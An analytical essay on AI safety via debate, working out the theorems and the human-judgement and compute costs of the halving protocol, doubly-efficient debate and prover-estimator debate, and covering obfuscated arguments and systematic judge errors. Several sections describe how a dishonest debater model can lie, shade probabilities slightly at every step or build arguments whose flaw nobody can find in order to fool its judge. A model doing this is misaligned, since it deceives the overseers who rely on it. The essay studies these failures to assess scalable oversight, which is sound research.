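A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same oracle. The debate theorem relativizes because, if the disputed step at the end of the halving protocol is a question to the oracle, the judge can ask it without knowing how the oracle works. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained in their 2023 paper introducing doubly-efficient debate that it is false when computations can query an oracle.

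*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. To see why, suppose an answer depends on whether the number of yeses among 1,000 human judgements is odd or even, so that one false judgement reverses it. If a single prover reports all 1,000 and lies about one, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of catching the lie. In a debate, an opposing debater points to the lie, and the judge checks only that judgement.

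Chen and colleagues nevertheless drop the second debater and design single-prover protocols for computations that can tolerate a few wrong judgements. They object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The objection about truthfulness seems slightly unfair, since training is meant to make truthfulness the winning strategy. But the example does depend on Bob wanting to expose the lie and knowing where it is.

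### Why these theorems don't provide a risk number

In the halving protocol, Alice has to run the computation to find the configuration at its midpoint, and Bob has to run it to check her answer. This is trivial for 2²⁰ steps, but for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The theorem places no limit on the debaters' work. Doubly-efficient debate is designed to avoid this problem by keeping the honest debater's work polynomial. Irving and colleagues also note that their protocol for simulations works only if the simulations are deterministic. A randomised computation has no single correct midpoint, and human judgement varies too.

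The theorems also assume optimal play. Once Bob picks a half that is true, Alice can tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win. If Bob makes this mistake independently with the same probability e in every round, he is still disputing a false claim after k rounds with probability (1 − e)ᵏ.

| Rounds | 0.1% error per round | 1% error per round | 5% error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
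| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

To catch 99% of false answers in a 20-round debate, Bob would need an error rate e of about 0.05% per round. In a 1,000-round debate, he would need about 0.001%. The theorem sets e to zero, so it can't tell us what e would be for a trained model.

The judge's mistakes are harder to summarise, because Alice has some choice over where to put her false step. The judge checks only one step, so a 1% chance of misjudging the step Alice chooses adds only about 1% to the total. But if the judge always gets one kind of step in a million wrong, and a mistake there leads to the answer Alice wants, she can put her false step there every time and win, even though the judge's average accuracy is excellent. A developer would therefore need to know how often the judge errs on the steps a clever opponent would choose, which is much harder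 to measure than average accuracy.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater may also pick the wrong half because nobody can tell which half contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is false, though neither can find the flaw.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it is prime. She picks some number X and claims that it has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the secret factors.

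*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends this to many intervals. The dishonest debater divides the range into, for example, a million intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. If the honest debater picks one at random, he has at most a 2 in a million chance of finding a false claim, so his opponent can lie with almost no risk. Otherwise, he has to search them all.

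Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is hard, so his failure to find one proves little. He could also multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of his opponent about the product. If the copy again claims that no interval contains a factor, he can prove it wrong. But this works only if the copy can't tell his number from the real one, and for some problems, making a realistic example with a known answer is as hard as solving the original.

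There is also a general method that needs no number theory. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose an unrelated statement A that is 50% likely to be true, then claim "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Each can be split again in the same way, giving four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true. An honest argument of the same size could look almost identical.

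### The human debate experiments

A team at OpenAI found the problem in experiments it began in 2019. People played both debaters, usually on questions from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest side kept evading questions. A stricter format helped with the evasion and cross-examination helped with ambiguity, but long arguments with hidden flaws remained a problem.

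In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but could not find the mistake.

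By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were long too. Some had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out, and on the final claim where the two sides disagreed most, one side's confidence was roughly 100% and the other's 96%. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

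They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments are good evidence that people can construct these arguments but weak evidence about how often they would win. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) take the experiments as a sign that debate may naturally drift towards obfuscation in some settings. That is plausible, but a person assigned to defend a wrong answer differs from a model in training, and might look harder for tricks than the model would or miss tricks it would find.

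Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the conclusions a judge can trust shrink from NEXP to a class called MA. MA contains the problems for which someone can write out a complete proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checker can verify using some random choices. This restriction removes much of the original appeal of debate, which was the hope of trusting arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

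The more fragile an argument is, the more checking it needs. If a single false claim among 1,024 can ruin it, a random checker must examine 973 claims for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If the argument fails only when at least 5% of its claims are false, 59 random checks are enough.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having the debater write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that a person could judge. A debate that expanded only the disputed step would need about 2,000 steps, while writing out the full argument would take a million.

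## What does doubly-efficient debate cost once its constants are written out?

If human judgement is a fixed yes or no, doubly-efficient debate takes one human judgement per debate, and the honest debater always wins. If human judgement is partly random, the constants in the published proof come to about 20 million judgements per debate, and the verdict may still be wrong two times in five. Both results come from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and both numbers of judgements are constant in O-notation.

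### The definition and the theorems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a debate protocol by the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle that represents human judgement. In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest debater's time is polynomial in the length of the problem. The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the problem and of a single oracle question, and the number of questions is ideally constant. The definition captures the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie by requiring that a dishonest debater should lose even with no time limit.

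The debaters may query the oracle too, but only the judge's queries go to real people and so require human labour. The debaters' queries represent the model predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in training.

The table gives the three main theorems for a computation of T steps that uses S bits of memory and asks oracle questions of l bits. K measures how sensitive the computation is to changes in human judgement.

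| Theorem | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1: fixed judgement | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | Always | Never |
| 5.3: fixed judgement, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always | Never |
| 6.2: random judgement, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | At least 3/5 | At most 2/5 |

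Theorem 5.1 uses the halving protocol. The honest debater's work is now close to T because the theorem covers only polynomial-length computations, and it offers no new way to shorten exponential ones. The judge still has to read about log T configurations of S bits each, which is a problem if S is large.

Theorem 5.3 uses cross-examination to remove that problem. As with the circuit of logic gates, Alice writes everything out and the judge reads only the parts relevant to the step that Bob disputes. Under both theorems, the judge finishes by checking a single step, which contains at most one question for a person, so the constant in O(1) is 1.

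Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 extend the results to problems where Alice must first propose a solution, such as a plan and its justification. The debate is then about a computation that checks her proposal, and the number of human judgements stays the same.

### The protocol for random judgement

People disagree, so a fixed yes or no is often unrealistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan for reviewing the literature includes an instruction to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Perhaps three in four qualified people would say that a particular study has such a flaw.

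The computation is now random, since it can go differently depending on who answers. The "correct" answer is yes if the computation outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. They go through all T steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given everything so far. For the question about the flawed study, she should say 0.75.
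2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Cross-examination keeps either from seeing the other's number first.
3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If Alice supplies 0.70 and Bob 0.55, the result is 0.25.
4. If the result is at most Alice's stated probability, the bit is 1. Here 0.25 is below 0.75, so they record that the study is flawed and continue.
5. Bob may stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share of yeses with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough.
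6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict and nobody consults a person at all.

The shared random number prevents Alice from stating an honest probability of 0.75 and then choosing whichever outcome suits her. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is.

Alice can still shade her probabilities slightly. If she says 0.751 when the truth is 0.750, neither Bob nor the judge is likely to notice, and she can do the same at every step. K matters because the protocol has to ensure that a million small lies can't add up to a false verdict.

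### What K measures

Suppose we replace the oracle O with a slightly different one, O′, which stands for the same people with slightly different opinions. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at O if

|P(M outputs 1 with O) − P(M outputs 1 with O′)| < K · (largest change in the probability of a yes to any question)

for every O′ and every input. If K is 1 and no probability moves by more than 0.01, the final probability moves by less than 0.01.

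Some long computations have a small K. If M picks one clause of a contract at random and reports whether a person approves of it, K is about 1 however many clauses there are. But if M approves a 1,000-clause contract only when a person approves every clause, K is about 1,000. That contract always passes if a person is certain to approve each clause, but only 37% of the time if each probability falls to 0.999.

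This is awkward because Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with laws and contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. They note that K grows at most in proportion to T, and that the judge saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

Redundancy can lower K. Suppose each clause passes if a majority of 101 people approve it, and at least 90% of people agree about every clause. By my calculation from the binomial probabilities, K then falls from about 1,000 to about 4, because small shifts in opinion hardly ever change a majority. However, the debaters must produce a transcript about 100 times longer.

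Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, but they measure fragility differently. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For such computations, their protocol needs only one prover and O(1/ε) human judgements, provided a cheating prover is limited to polynomial time. At ε = 1%, that means 100 judgements multiplied by a constant they leave out. The contract that needs every clause approved isn't ε-robust either, since one changed answer reverses the result.

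### Putting in the constants

The proof sets a precision parameter d = 150K, rounded up, and uses it to fix how close everyone's probabilities have to be. With K = 1:

- An honest Alice states each probability to within 1/(8d), or 1/1,200.
- Bob stops the debate if her figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), or 1/300.
- The judge rules against Alice if her figure differs from the sample by at least 1/(4d), or 1/600.

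Bob's estimate and the judge's sample should each be within 1/1,200 of the truth. If Bob sees a gap of 1/300, the true gap is at least 1/400, so the judge sees a gap of at least 1/600 and agrees with him. If Alice is honest, her error and the judge's together stay below 1/600, so she wins. If Alice's lies are too small for Bob to catch, they change each probability by less than 1/d. By the definition of K, they then change the final result by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

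To get this precision, the judge draws

r = 192 · d² · ln 100

samples. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human judgements. For K = 10 it is about 2 billion, which would take a quarter of the world's population if each person answered once. At ten seconds per judgement, even the smaller figure amounts to 28 years of full-time work for one person.

In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the expense of human judgement as a challenge for earlier theory and called for "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of queries. An informal theorem on a later slide gives this number as O(1).

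For most computations, it would be simpler for people to carry out M themselves and answer every question as it came up. That takes at most T judgements and gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, compared with 3/5 for debate. With the published constants and K = 1, debate can therefore save human judgements only when the computation contains more than 20 million of them. For debate to save any on a computation with a billion, K would have to be about 7 or less.

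### How much of the cost is slack?

Part of the 20 million comes from a loose inequality. The proof uses 2·exp(−s²N/3) as an upper bound on the chance that a sample of N judgements misses the true probability by s or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a tighter bound of 2·exp(−2s²N) for the same samples, so the judge can reach the same confidence with a sixth as many judgements. With s still 1/1,200 and the failure probability still 1/50, the judge needs about 3.3 million.

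Most of the remaining judgements are needed to reach the required precision. When opinion is evenly split, the average of N judgements is typically off by about 1/(2√N), so halving the error takes four times as many judgements. By the normal approximation, a precision of 1/1,200 takes about 1.9 million judgements and 1/600 takes about 490,000, and a better inequality can't lower these figures.

A less demanding proof can reduce the sample, because the constant 150 is also a choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the loss small between the computation's 2/3 and the debate's 3/5. Their argument still works with d = 16K, but true claims then win at least 58% of the time and false claims up to 46%. Using d = 16K together with Hoeffding's inequality reduces the sample to about 38,000 judgements at K = 1.

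| Choice of constants | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20 million | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality, same precision | 3.3 million | 330 million | 33 billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality, d = 16K | 38,000 | 3.8 million | 380 million |

The headline figure is therefore about 500 times what debate requires, so it isn't a suitable estimate. But the requirement still grows with K² in every row, and developers don't know K for any realistic task.

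### Repeating the debate

A verdict that is wrong up to 40% of the time is by itself no use in a safety case. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict fixes this with fairly few repetitions. If each of n independent debates is right with probability at least 3/5, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority by exp(−2n(1/10)²) = exp(−0.02n). This bound falls to one in a million at n = 691, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 550.

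Each further tenfold reduction in the error probability takes only about 115 more debates, so one in a billion takes 1,037. Most of the human work comes from the sampling. If Bob stops every debate, 691 debates with the published constants use nearly 14 billion human judgements to answer one question. Setting d = 16K narrows the gap between true and false claims, which raises the number of debates to about 1,800 and moves the cut-off from 50% to 52%, but the total falls to about 67 million judgements.

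Drawing fresh random numbers and fresh human answers for each debate doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. Suppose a sound caffeine study uses an unfamiliar statistical method, and 90% of qualified people wrongly call it flawed. An honest Alice has to predict 0.9, the judge's sample confirms it, and the study drops out of about nine debates in ten. If enough studies use that method, nearly all 691 debates reach the same wrong conclusion.

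If one question in 1,000 depends on a shared mistake of this kind, the error rate across all questions stays near one in 1,000, although the calculation for random error gives one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is simply wrong on some questions.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses this problem by assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. The proposed protocol lets Bob tamper with some of the oracle's answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that holds up despite those errors. Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known true answer. That objection seems hard to answer, because a risk bound would need a value for ε, not just the assumption that it is small.

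### Could people's judgements count as fixed?

The gap between one judgement and 20 million is a reason to treat the majority opinion as the oracle's answer. Every question then has a fixed yes or no answer, so the deterministic protocol applies. If 90% of people agree about the disputed question, a vote among 23 people chosen at random finds the majority opinion with an error probability below one in a million.

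But Bob chooses which question to dispute, so he can search the whole transcript for the most evenly split one and challenge an honest Alice there. If opinion on that question is split 51 to 49, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 69,000 as the number of people needed for the same confidence, and on an exact tie no number is enough. With only 23 voters, Bob would win nearly half the time. Treating judgement as fixed is therefore reasonable for tasks made entirely of clear questions, but not if even one step in a million is closely split.

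### Does training need the full sample every time?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the human effort in training by the number of queries the judge makes. In the worst case, where every training debate uses the full sample, a million debates at K = 1 could take 20 trillion judgements. But the judge samples only when Bob stops a debate. Bob loses at least 98% of the time when he stops an honest Alice, so well-trained debaters should rarely call on the judge.

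Developers can't shrink the sample and keep the same rule. Suppose the true probability is 0.75, Alice says so, and the judge asks 100 people. Her figure is within 1/600 of the sample proportion only if exactly 75 of them say yes, which happens about 9% of the time. Bob would win the other 91% of the time, and training would teach him to challenge honest answers.

A different reward could work with one judgement per debate. Suppose Alice states p, Bob states q, and one person answers y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice could receive (y − q)² − (y − p)², which is positive on average only if her figure is closer to the truth than Bob's. Each reward would be mostly noise, but training averages over many debates.

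Detecting a small error still takes many judgements. If Bob is exactly right and Alice is off by five percentage points, it takes about 300 judgements before the average penalty is as large as the noise. If she is off by 1/600, it takes about 270,000. No single debate needs to supply them all, because the judgements can come from debates about different questions as long as the model makes similar errors in each. Such consistency is plausible for a neural network, but Theorem 6.2 doesn't cover this reward or this kind of averaging.

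Once the model is deployed, the debate still runs but nobody consults people, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The limits of 3/5 and 2/5 assume a judge who samples real opinions after an objection, so they don't directly apply to deployment, where safety depends on how well Bob has learned to object.

### The machine-checked proof

A computer has checked a version of the proof of Theorem 6.2, which is an unusual advantage for a result in AI safety. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every logical step. Irving (2023) announced it in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step", and said the main purpose of the formalization was to learn Lean 4.

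The Lean version treats the shared random number as a fixed part of the protocol, whereas in the paper Alice and Bob generate it together. It also uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The 20 million figure comes from the printed proof, so it hasn't been machine-checked.

According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, the Lean proof covers correctness but not memory use, and counts only oracle queries as time. A safety case could cite the proof as strong evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions, but not as evidence that K is small or that training finds the honest strategy.

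The figure of 3/5 was also never meant as an engineering target. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the completeness and soundness figures were marks out of five, Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only needed to be above 1/2. That is enough for complexity theory, because repeating the protocol can bring the probability of success close to 1.

### The whole argument has to be written out

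The debaters' compute requirements also have large constants. In the proof, an honest debater draws 192d²·ln(100T) samples from its own predictions of human judgement to state each probability accurately enough. With K = 1 and a million steps, this is about 80 million samples per step and 80 trillion in total. Drawing them at a million predictions a second would take two and a half years.

A language model could output a probability directly instead of sampling. For every question that comes up, that probability would have to be within a twelfth of a percentage point of the share of people who would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the debaters' knowledge of human judgement may be too strong, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

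The more basic burden is T, the length of the full argument that Alice has to write out in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into such steps. If any physical computation can be simulated with at most a polynomial slowdown, as many computer scientists believe, then a human-checkable version always exists and is only polynomially longer.

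A polynomial bound can still allow an argument far too long to write out. The post suggests that when a model answers from a learned hunch, a human-checkable justification might be about as long as the model's entire training dataset. The theorem would still hold for such a question, and the judge would have little work to do, but Alice couldn't finish her opening statement. Expanding only the disputed part brings back obfuscated arguments. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the problem of finding a protocol in which the honest debater works efficiently without a complete human-checkable transcript.

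## What does prover-estimator debate cost for a chosen error rate?

Prover-estimator debate keeps the honest debater's work manageable without requiring a complete human-checkable argument, a problem the 2023 paper left open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. With the corrected theorem, a developer can choose an error rate and calculate how much computation one debate needs. For a computation of a million steps, guaranteeing fewer than 5% wrong answers takes about 4.5·10²⁵ calls to the debaters' model if the argument works by halving. Arguments that still hold when some subclaims are false need far fewer calls. Even for these, debate provably takes less work than reading the full argument only when that argument has more than 10²³ steps.

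### The protocol, round by round

In the earlier protocols, Bob chooses which of Alice's subclaims to dispute, and he has to guess when her argument is obfuscated. In prover-estimator debate, Bob is the estimator and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, chooses which of his estimates to dispute.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
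2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple rule that everyone accepts, such as a majority vote, turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He might say that each of two subclaims is 50% likely and that exactly one of them is true.
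4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After d rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer takes the place of the draw.

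If p is Bob's probability for the current claim, Alice's reward in a round is

ρ^(−k) · s · (outcome − p),

where k counts down from d to 0, the outcome is 1 or 0, and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake therefore grows by a factor of ρ each round, from ρ^(−d) in the first round to 1 in the last, and the opening reward is smaller still, at ρ^(−(d+1)).

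One trick is for Alice to defend a false claim F with an unrelated statement A and "if A, then F". Under the old rules, Bob had to guess which of the two was false. Now he says that each is 50% likely and that exactly one is true, which agrees with his view that F is false. Alice then has to say whether 50% is too high or too low for one of them. She doesn't know which one is true either, so on average she earns nothing.

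Bob can't use the same noncommittal answer against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it only a 40% chance. She supports it with five true subclaims, under a rule that the claim holds if at least two of them do. To be consistent, Bob must give a 60% chance that four or more subclaims fail together. The average number of failures is then at least 2.4, so he must give at least one subclaim a 48% chance of failing. Alice knows that subclaim is true and disputes it. Bob's error has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 48, a factor of 1.25, but the stake has grown by the same factor. If he switches to the truth instead, the draw comes out yes and Alice collects immediately. Either way, he loses more by lying than he saved in the opening reward.

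### How stable does an argument have to be?

A step in an argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most e in the probability of each subclaim causes an error of at most ρ·e in the probability of the claim, however the subclaims' errors are correlated. In this example ρ is 1.25.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with studies of a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies really support the drug, and the rule is to accept it if more than half do. Bob puts a 1% chance on each of the 60 being wrong, so on average 0.6 of them are wrong. Removing the majority takes 15 wrong studies, which can happen at most 0.6/15 = 4% of the time. That is four times the 1% chance for each study, so ρ = 4. If only 46 of the 90 studies supported the drug, a single wrong one would remove the majority and ρ would be 46.

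Bob can defeat a correct argument if it is too unstable. Suppose an argument is a chain of 1,000 true steps, all of them needed, and Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His estimate for the conclusion is off by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice can dispute only the small error in a step, so Bob wins unless the stake has grown a thousandfold.

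Unstable arguments make the protocol less useful, because Alice may fail to win with one even when it is correct. They do not make false claims easier to defend, so the protocol is no less safe. The proof that Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice does not use stability. However, on a question with no stable argument, the honest answer may earn Alice no more than the wrong one, in which case training would not favour it. The developer would have to notice this from Alice's low average reward.

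It is unclear how many useful questions have stable arguments. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes pointed out that conjunctive arguments and proofs that need every step fall outside the definition of stability used at the time. She also thought that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she had first used to describe obfuscated arguments. She had asked how to tell good long arguments from obfuscated ones, and distrusting both can always make a protocol safe but doesn't answer that question.

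The 2026 definition makes stability a matter of degree. A step that needs all q of its subclaims now has ρ = q, so the theorem covers it, but debating it saves nothing compared with searching the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the fuzzier ones, where evidence tends to be redundant. That division sounds sensible for a scientific review, but it would be harder to apply to a contract or software, where a single fault can matter and no formal proof may be available.

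### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 compares Alice's reward for honesty with her reward for lying. If she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the first of these conditions provability. For every strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who keeps her average reward below

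P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The slack η can be as small as the developer likes, but Bob needs more computation to achieve a smaller one. If the question is n bits long, the whole debate costs

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²)

calls to Alice's model. Measuring the cost this way assumes that Bob can draw on everything Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two must be the same model or similar ones, and that the result shouldn't hold if Alice is much stronger.

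Theorem 6.2 turns the comparison into an error rate. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives the best reply. If training ends within α = ε/ρ^(d+1) of such an equilibrium, and η is set to the same value, Alice answers a fraction of less than 5ε of the questions wrongly. The proof allows 2ε for questions on which provability or stability fails, ε for Bob's slack and 2ε for the shortfall in training.

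Substituting this η into the cost gives

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ · ρ^(2d+2) / ε²,

multiplied by a constant that the O-notation hides. The calculations below set that constant to 1 and take n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, which guarantees an error rate below 5%.

### Halving a million steps

In plain halving, a claim holds only if the claims about both halves are true, so q = 2 and ρ = 2. Twenty rounds cover 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. The required slack is

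η = 0.01 / 2²¹ ≈ 4.8·10⁻⁹,

and the cost is

2 · 64 · 1,000 · 8,000 / (4.8·10⁻⁹)² ≈ 4.5·10²⁵ calls.

At a billion calls a second, this would take about 1.4 billion years. Simply reading the transcript would take 1,048,576 steps.

With these constants, the proven compute bound for halving exceeds the transcript's length at every problem size. Each extra round doubles the transcript's length but more than quadruples the debate's compute, because ρ is squared in the formula.

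### Steps that survive false subclaims

In general, the transcript's length grows like q^d and the debate's cost like ρ^(2d), so the cost can eventually fall below the length only if ρ² is less than q. A claim that needs only two of its five subclaims to be true meets this condition easily. If all five are true, four would have to be false to overturn the claim, so ρ = 5/4 and ρ² is about 1.56.

The crossover still comes late. At depth 33, the debate takes more calls (2.3·10²³) than the transcript has steps (1.2·10²³). Debate first takes fewer at depth 34, with 3.9·10²³ calls against 5.8·10²³ steps, but both computations are too large to run in practice.

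| Guaranteed error rate | Halving, 20 rounds (10⁶ steps) | Two of five, 9 rounds (2·10⁶ steps) | Two of five, 34 rounds (5.8·10²³ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5·10²⁵ | 1.0·10¹⁷ | 3.9·10²³ |
| 1% | 1.1·10²⁷ | 2.6·10¹⁸ | 9.8·10²⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1.1·10²⁹ | 2.6·10²⁰ | 9.8·10²⁶ |
| One in a million | 1.1·10³⁵ | 2.6·10²⁶ | 9.8·10³² |

The middle two columns of figures show how much stability affects the computation required. For arguments of roughly a million steps, moving from halving to the two-of-five rule reduces it by a factor of more than 400 million. The move also makes lies much easier to catch in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers would need to see on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards carried a useful signal. That is about a million debates for halving and seven or eight for nine rounds of the two-of-five rule. Bob's estimation within each debate takes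 most of the computation.

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires 100 times as much computation. In doubly-efficient debate, repetition achieved the same reduction with about 115 extra debates. Repetition doesn't help in prover-estimator debate, because the 5% error rate is a share of questions, and the trained model may give the same wrong answer to the same question every time. Lowering the guaranteed error rate to 1% also moves the crossover from depth 34 to depth 37.

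The cost is also sensitive to how many of the subclaims are true. If only three of the five are true at each step, the claim is still correct, but two failures are now enough to overturn it and ρ rises to 1.5. At depth 34, this multiplies the cost by about 350,000.

Adding more evidence to each step can help meet the condition for debate to win eventually, but it also increases the factor 2^(3q). The 90 drug studies meet the condition, since ρ² = 16 is well below q = 90, but the factor is then 2²⁷⁰, or about 10⁸¹. The factor appears because the proof has Bob write down a separate probability for every possible combination of answers. To reduce this factor, Alice would have to group the studies into small batches, and each layer of grouping adds another round and another factor of ρ².

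### The assumptions are stricter than the conclusion

Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice is wrong less than 5% of the time. In the halving case, training must come within 4.8·10⁻⁹ of equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show that any training process gets that close. Provability and stability can each fail on at most the same fraction of questions, about one in 210 million.

These conditions follow from the sizes of the rewards. Alice gains only 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth, from being honest, but she can lose up to 1 in the last round alone. If her argument breaks down on even a tiny share of questions, her losses there could outweigh her gains from honesty on the rest. The share of such questions therefore has to be smaller than the reward for honesty.

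A developer would struggle to defend an assumption this strong. To prove that a model tells the truth on 95% of questions, the developer must assume that it can correctly answer every subclaim it might face on all but one question in 210 million. The theorem isn't circular, because a model may know an answer without giving it, and debate is meant to make the model give the answers it knows. But anyone who could show that a model was this reliable on subclaims would probably have already learned most of what they wanted to know about its abilities.

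The two-of-five rule is less demanding, with a limit of about one question in 930 at nine rounds and about one in 246,000 at 34 rounds. An ordinary test could at least check the first figure, if the questions have known answers.

The small reward for honesty also makes a failure harder to notice. If last-round rewards of plus or minus one half are common, as they would be if Bob often said 50%, an average over N debates is typically off by 0.5/√N. A developer would need about 10¹⁶ debates to measure Alice's average reward to within 4.8·10⁻⁹.

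### These are sufficient costs

These figures come from one way of constructing Bob. The theorem shows that this much computation is enough, but not that it is necessary. A trained estimator could need far less.

The construction starts with a Bob who assigns every combination of answers the same probability. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's own behaviour, that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by more than a margin δ. If it finds one, it shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates and looks again. The proof shows that this stops after at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections. Alice can then no longer distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth, on average over the questions, so she can't gain by disputing them.

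Setting the hidden constant to 1 made the estimate too low. The proof uses δ = η/(2d+1), and at 20 rounds this and the 9 together multiply the required computation by about 38. Other parts of the bound probably make it much too high, because a neural network that estimates probabilities well doesn't store every correction made during training and needn't list all 2^q combinations of answers.

Each correction in the construction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure can't be run. It proves that a Bob of a certain size exists, but developers would have to find one by training. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the 2025 announcement, raised the possibility that the existence of a small Bob is too weak a result to matter in practice. Training could also go wrong in ways that the cost formula doesn't capture. Guan and Hou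 (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that agents trained in prover-estimator games settled into degenerate strategies.

### A cheaper protocol for the same problems

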